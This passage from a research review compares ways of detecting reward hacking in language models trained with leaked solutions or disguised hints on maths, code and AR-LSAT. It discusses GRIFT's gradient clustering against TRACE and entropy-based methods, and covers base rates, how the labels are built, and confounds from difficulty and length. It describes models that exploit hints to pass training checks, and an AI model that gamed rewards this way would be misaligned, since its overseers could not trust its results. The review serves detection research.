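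TRACE has also done much better on hinted maths in another study, *When Confidence Rises Too Early* by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.94 on three small models given the same kind of disguised hint. They tuned its threshold on labelled data and used models that had already learned to exploit the hint, whereas GRIFT's advantage in maths comes from early checkpoints. Their own method replaces TRACE's repeated sampling with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction at each cut-off. It reached an F1 score of about 0.9 on all three models and took less than half a second per question, compared with about 4 seconds for TRACE. They mention that gradient-based detection takes a lot of computation, but they did not test GRIFT.

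Wang, Pham and colleagues also tested whether clustering simpler representations would work as well as clustering gradients. On maths, hidden states from the same layers reached 0.61–0.66 over the first three checkpoints, and text embeddings reached 0.50–0.58. The gradients therefore added information, although hidden states provided much of the same signal without a backward pass.

### When hacks dominate

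At step 20 of the maths training, about 92% of responses were hacks, and GRIFT's F1 fell to 0.16. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so when nearly all responses are hacks, it may split the hacks between the two clusters. On AR-LSAT, a third cluster had appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77.

Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that detection matters most early on, when developers can still intervene. But someone auditing a finished model may well be working with one that nearly always hacks. Adding responses from an earlier checkpoint might restore the balance between hacking and non-hacking responses, but the clusters could then separate responses by checkpoint instead of by behaviour.

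The base rate also makes the F1 scores hard to interpret. When 92% of responses are hacks, flagging every response as a hack gives an F1 of 0.96 if hacks are the target class, and calling every response honest gives 0.15 if honest responses are. Wang, Pham and colleagues don't specify which class they used, or whether they averaged the two scores. At AR-LSAT's highest reported hacking rate, 78.3%, flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.88 on hacks, higher than GRIFT's usual 0.80.

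A more practical test avoids F1. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped training before hacks took over, sampled correct responses, filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. These are the accuracies without help from a leaked solution:

| Data used for fine-tuning | Maths | Code | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
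| Selected with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Selected with GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

GRIFT came first each time, but the test sets were small. Its lead over TRACE was about nine problems in maths, seven on AR-LSAT and 21 in code. Training on prompts without leaks gave 48.4% in maths and 36.5% in code, so filtering recovered only part of the loss.

### What counts as a hack

For maths and code, the ground truth comes from swapping the correct solution in the prompt for a wrong one. If the model then fails, its original correct response counts as a hack. If it still answers correctly, the original response counts as honest.

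Changing the problem number is a real intervention, but the model writes a new response afterwards, so the label describes how it behaves on the question and not necessarily how it produced the first response. A model might calculate 36 when the problem number is 36, then get confused and answer 57 when the number is 57. Its original calculation would wrongly count as a hack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues avoid this particular error by removing the hint instead of replacing it.

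On AR-LSAT, GPT-5 labels a response a hack if its reasoning contains any material error, even if the model simply made a mistake and reached the right answer by luck. The label measures the quality of the reasoning, not whether the model used it. The AR-LSAT result shows that GRIFT agrees with GPT-5 more closely than a weaker reader does. It can't show that gradients reveal hacks that no reader could find, because GPT-5 sees only the text.

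### Length, difficulty and the hint itself

Response length alone probably doesn't explain GRIFT's results. In maths and on AR-LSAT, hacking and honest responses differed in average length by only about 5%, measured in characters, and in maths the longer type changed between checkpoints. However, Wang, Pham and colleagues didn't match individual responses by length or report average lengths for code. Cao and colleagues don't control for length in SART.

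A bigger concern is that the swapped-hint labels partly separate easy questions from hard ones, because a model given a wrong hint usually answers correctly if it can solve the question itself and incorrectly if it can't. A fingerprint that only reflected difficulty could therefore score well. Wang, Pham and colleagues kept only test problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in four attempts, which removes the hardest problems but doesn't make the two groups equally difficult. A better control would compare hacking and honest responses to the same question, for instance from a model trained with leaks and one trained without them. SART's experiments don't control for difficulty either.

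The presence of the hint is less of a problem. In GRIFT's maths and code tests, honest and hacking responses both answer prompts that contain the leaked solution, so the clusters can't simply reflect whether the prompt contains a hint. SART's tasks have a similar safeguard because the shortcut feature appears in every input. Some of TRACE's original tests lack this safeguard because their honest group also includes responses to prompts without a hint.

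### From a suspicious response to a token

Even if GRIFT correctly identifies a hack, it doesn't show where the answer came from. The fingerprint combines the gradients of every token in the response, and its 1,024 numbers don't correspond to words in the prompt. A token gradient could point to the disguised problem number directly.

GRIFT also needs a batch that contains both kinds of behaviour and someone to label the clusters. A gradient share can be computed for a single response, with no labelling. But it has no threshold, so a prompt share of 0.3 doesn't by itself indicate a shortcut, whereas GRIFT assigns each response to one of two groups.

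The methods could be combined. Wang, Joshi and colleagues grouped responses by their TRACE scores and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the disguised problem numbers without being told about them. GRIFT's clusters could be compared in the same way. Token gradients could then rank the words in the suspicious prompts, and replacing the problem number would test whether it was the cause. The labelled maths responses could also be used to compare GRIFT directly with gradient shares, which neither Wang, Pham and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues have done.
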